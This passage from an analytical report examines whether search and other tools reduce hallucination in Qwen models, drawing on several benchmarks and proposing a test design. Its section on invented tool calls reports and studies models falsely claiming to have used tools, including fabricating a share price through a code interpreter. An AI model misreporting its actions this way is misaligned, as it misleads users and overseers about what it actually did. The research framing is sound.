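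A model that declined every question would score 0. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge this as a limitation, since such a model would have ranked fourth among the 36 they tested. The index measures a model's tendency to guess as well as its knowledge. Claude 4.5 Haiku got only 16% of the questions right, but it gave a wrong answer to just 26% of the rest, so its index was about −6, far above Qwen3-Max-Thinking's.

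The test allows no tools, so the score can't show whether search helped this model. It does suggest why search might help, since the questions come from published sources and a search could plausibly correct many of the wrong answers.

The score also suggests that the model overestimates its knowledge, so it may search too rarely when it can choose. But Alibaba may have trained Qwen3-Max-Thinking to search for obscure facts regardless of its confidence, and a test without search wouldn't show this.

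The results for a later flagship show how far hallucination can fall without any tools. According to *Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power*, Qwen3.7-Max scored 14 on the index and had a hallucination rate of 23%. Jackson and colleagues define this rate as

wrong answers / (wrong + partly right + declined).

Together, the two figures imply that Qwen3.7-Max answered about 30% of all questions correctly and 16% incorrectly, and declined more than half. Its share of right answers may be no higher than the January model's, but its share of wrong answers is less than half the January model's, which was at least 34%. Most of the improvement could therefore come from declining more often. Anyone who compared the two models in Qwen Chat with search on could easily attribute this change to search.

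The −34 score also comes from the original version of the benchmark. According to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the October 2026 version dropped questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores. Claude Fable 5.2 leads the new version with 67, but that score isn't directly comparable with the January results.

### Other models with search on and off

Search can remove most wrong answers to short factual questions. Wizwand's *Fact-seeking Question Answering on SimpleQA no web* lists OpenAI's GPT-5-thinking as answering 55% of SimpleQA questions correctly and 40% incorrectly without browsing. Fan and colleagues note that the same model answers 95.1% correctly with web search, so it gets at most 4.9% wrong.

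More recent models also gain from search. Braintrust's *You.com vs built-in web search* (2026) reports that a commercial search product raised accuracy by between 34.2 and 76.4 percentage points across four models, including the Chinese models DeepSeek V4 and GLM-5.2. The gap between the best and worst models fell from 47.9 points without search to 5.6 points with the product. This suggests that a model with poor recall can largely catch up once it can look things up, which is encouraging for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. But accuracy also rises when a model correctly answers questions it had previously declined, so some of the gain may not reflect fewer hallucinations.

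Fan and colleagues designed *HalluHard* to be more like real use. Its 950 opening questions cover legal cases, academic research, medical guidelines and programming. A second model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions, so each conversation has three answers. The instructions require the model to cite sources for its factual claims.

For the first three subjects, the researchers used 100 of the opening questions in each and sampled up to five claims from every answer, or at most 1,500 claims per subject. An automated judge searched for each cited source, read the full text where possible, and checked whether the source exists as described and whether it supports the claim. A claim that failed either check counted as a hallucination. For programming, the judge looked for packages, functions and arguments that don't exist, and a single one failed the whole answer.

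The table shows the percentage of hallucinated claims or, for programming, of failed answers, for the two models that Fan and colleagues tested with and without tools.

| | GPT-5.2-thinking, no search | GPT-5.2-thinking, search | Claude Opus 4.5, no search | Claude Opus 4.5, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal cases | 33.5 | 35.6 | 44.8 | 33.0 |
| Research questions | 75.3 | 52.6 | 84.0 | 29.6 |
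| Medical guidelines | 74.0 | 48.8 | 85.6 | 29.2 |
| Programming | 32.2 | 15.8 | 25.7 | 29.0 |
| Average | 53.8 | 38.2 | 60.0 | 30.2 |

Search halved the average hallucination rate for Claude Opus 4.5 and reduced it by a little under a third for GPT-5.2. The rate rose for GPT-5.2 on legal cases and for Opus on programming, but these increases are too small to show that search did harm, so it is safer to conclude only that it didn't help there. GPT-5.2's rate on legal cases varied by more than its increase with search when only the reasoning effort changed, from 28.8% at low effort to 33.5% at medium and 25.7% at high. The increase for Opus is 3.3 points, which could easily be chance with 600 answers in each condition.

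For research questions, Fan and colleagues also report how often each of the two checks failed. Subtracting the claims with a bad reference from all hallucinated claims leaves those whose source is real and correctly described but doesn't support them.

| Percentage of claims | GPT-5.2-thinking, no search | GPT-5.2-thinking, search | Claude Opus 4.5, no search | Claude Opus 4.5, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
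| Source missing or wrongly described | 28.1 | 6.4 | 38.6 | 7.0 |
| Real source that doesn't support the claim | 47.2 | 46.2 | 45.4 | 22.6 |

For GPT-5.2, nearly all of the improvement came from reducing bad references. The share of claims citing a real source that didn't support them barely changed. These errors are also harder for users to catch, because the link works and the paper is on the right topic. One example in *HalluHard* is a claim that the SimpleQA benchmark covers time-sensitive knowledge. The citation is correct, but according to the cited paper, SimpleQA requires answers that don't change over time.

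Claude Opus 4.5 did much better on the same questions. Fan and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from the sources each model chose. Claude cited more encyclopedic pages, while GPT-5.2 cited more research papers, many of which are PDFs that the models couldn't open from the search results. A model that has seen only a paper's title and abstract can cite it accurately but still guess at its details.

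Qwen3-Max-Thinking could have the same problem, since Alibaba's web extractor may miss PDFs. If the model gets only snippets in Qwen Chat, search would help it name real sources more than describe them accurately.

The benchmark probably overstates the benefit of search in ordinary conversation. A model asked to cite sources without search must recall them from training, and a true statement with an invented reference counts as a hallucination. Most people asking a quick question don't ask for references, so those errors wouldn't arise. The judge also makes mistakes. In a check of about 120 claims, it agreed with two human reviewers 87.9% of the time on whether a source supported a claim, while the reviewers agreed with each other 92.5% of the time.

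Hallucinations also became more common in later answers on the subjects that required citations. Between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in a first answer reappeared later in the conversation, apparently because the model's input included its earlier mistakes. A search that prevents an error in the first answer may therefore prevent several more, a benefit that single-question tests like SimpleQA don't measure.

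Second, Fan and colleagues found that models were more likely to guess, rather than decline to answer, when asked short questions about little-known artworks and papers than about invented ones. Perhaps this is because their training data contained no trace of the invented items but a faint trace of the real ones, which was enough to prompt a guess. Search can help most with such obscure facts, provided the model can detect how weak its knowledge is.

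*HalluHard* didn't test any Qwen models. The Chinese models it tested had average hallucination rates between 75.8% and 80.1%, all without search, because their APIs didn't provide it. Search probably reduces hallucination in Qwen3-Max-Thinking too, since it lowered the average rate for both models that had it, and accuracy rose sharply in the simpler tests. But the size of the reduction can't be predicted from these results, because two leading models with search differed by more than 20 points on research questions.

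### Invented tool calls

A model can also claim to have used a tool when it didn't. For example, it might write that it checked the weather service and found 18 degrees when there was no weather service to check. *The Reasoning Trap* (Yin, Sha and colleagues, 2025) tested whether training a model to reason makes this more common.

They chose 296 tools, such as one for looking up restaurant addresses, and wrote requests that required them. They then withheld those tools. In one set-up, the user asked for a tool by name, but the model had none. In the other, the model had only an irrelevant tool, such as a calculator for a question about the weather. The correct response in both was to say that the necessary tool was missing. A language model judged whether the tested model had invented a tool or misused the irrelevant one.

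Yin and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with reinforcement learning on tool-use tasks, once with a written reasoning step before each call and once without.

| | Invented use, no tools | Invented or wrong use, irrelevant tool | Score on the training task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 34.8% | 54.7% | 0.22 |
| Trained without reasoning | 41.4% | 63.6% | 0.28 |
| Trained with reasoning | 90.2% | 100.0% | 0.45 |

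The model that learned to reason before acting became much better at its task but almost never reported that a tool was missing. Training on grade-school mathematics without tools also raised both rates. Yin and colleagues rule out a general decline in following instructions, because the model's scores on two tests of this fell only from 62.4 to 59.8 and from 60.8 to 59.4.

They conclude that the effect is most closely associated with reasoning rather than with reinforcement learning itself. The comparison supports this, but the trained model that reasoned also learned far more from its training than the other, as its score shows. Some of its extra hallucination may come from having learned more strongly that calling a tool earns a reward.

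The results are much less dramatic for the Qwen3 models, which are more closely related to Qwen3-Max-Thinking. Yin and colleagues tested them as released, with thinking mode off and on.

| | No tools, thinking off | No tools, thinking on | Irrelevant tool, thinking off | Irrelevant tool, thinking on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 4.1% | 5.4% | 36.2% | 56.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 5.1% | 8.8% | 46.6% | 50.7% |

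With 296 requests in each test, the rise from 4.1% to 5.4% is only four responses. Only Qwen3-8B with an irrelevant tool shows a clear increase. Thinking mode may therefore make invention somewhat more common in these models, but none of these increases is close to the jump from 34.8% to 90.2%. More worrying, with thinking on, each model failed about half of the tests with an irrelevant tool.

That situation can easily arise in Model Studio. If a developer enables only the code interpreter and a user asks for today's share price, the model should reply that it can't look this up. But it might write a program that prints a plausible number and report that number as the price. The record would contain a real call that ran without errors.

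When the right tool is available, Alibaba's calling loop offers some protection against hallucination because the server supplies the real result. If the model falsely claims to have searched, the list of items in the Responses API shows that it didn't.

The habit isn't easy to train away. When the model had no tools, telling it not to use tools it didn't have lowered the rate only from 90.2% to 87.5%. Further training on pairs of honest and invented responses brought the rate down to 55.8%, but the score on the original task fell from 0.45 to 0.34. Yin and colleagues tested only requests that need a single tool call, so they can't show how invented results affect longer tasks.

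### A test that would settle the question

Testing Alibaba's claim would require giving the same questions to the same snapshot of the model with no tools, with each tool alone, and with all three available for the model to choose from. Thinking mode and the instructions would have to stay the same in every run, because changing either could affect how often the model guesses.

Published results usually cover only part of this question. OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)* charts seven models on three tests, but only without browsing. Google DeepMind's FACTS suite (2025) has a separate benchmark for recall without tools, and Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* lists search as another part of the suite. The two parts use different questions, so the difference between their scores wouldn't measure the effect of search.

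The questions should include cases where a tool ought to help and cases where it could do harm:

| Question about | Tool to switch on and off | Error to look for |
|---|---|---|
| An event after training ended | Search | An outdated answer that the model presents as current |
| An obscure older fact | Search | A wrong answer |
| A paper that doesn't exist | Search | A description of the paper |
| Something the user said in an earlier chat | Memory | A wrong detail |
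| Something the user never said | Memory | A claim to remember it |
| A general fact unrelated to the user | Memory | A wrong answer that appears only with memory on |
| A long calculation | Code interpreter | A wrong figure, or a rounded one that the model presents as exact |

Testers would then have to count right answers, wrong answers and refusals separately. Suppose that without search, the model gets 40 of 100 questions right, gets 20 wrong and declines 40. With search, it gets 65 right, gets 25 wrong and declines 10. Its accuracy has risen by 25 points and its score on the AA-Omniscience formula has doubled from 20 to 40, but it also gives five more wrong answers, so Alibaba's claim would be false for this model.

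Testers should count citation errors separately from factual errors. To avoid the problem in *HalluHard*, they shouldn't require references in the run without search. They could first compare the accuracy of the answers in all runs, then check whether each page cited in the search runs supports the sentence that cites it. They would need to save those pages at the time of the search.

One more run could test whether search makes the model more likely to admit that it doesn't know an answer. The search tool would work normally but return only irrelevant pages. A cautious model would decline to answer more often, while one that treats any search as confirmation would keep giving wrong answers. *LiveBrowseComp* used a similar set-up but reported only the drop in correct answers.

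Outsiders could run everything that doesn't involve memory through Model Studio. A thousand questions would be enough to detect fairly small effects. If turning on search changed whether the answer was wrong for 15% of the questions, in either direction, the standard error of the difference would be about 1.2 percentage points, so a net drop of three points in the share of wrong answers would probably be real.

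Most of the effort would go into checking citations. In *HalluHard*, two reviewers needed around ten hours to check about 120 claims, so testers would have to rely on an automated judge for most of the checking and have people review a sample.
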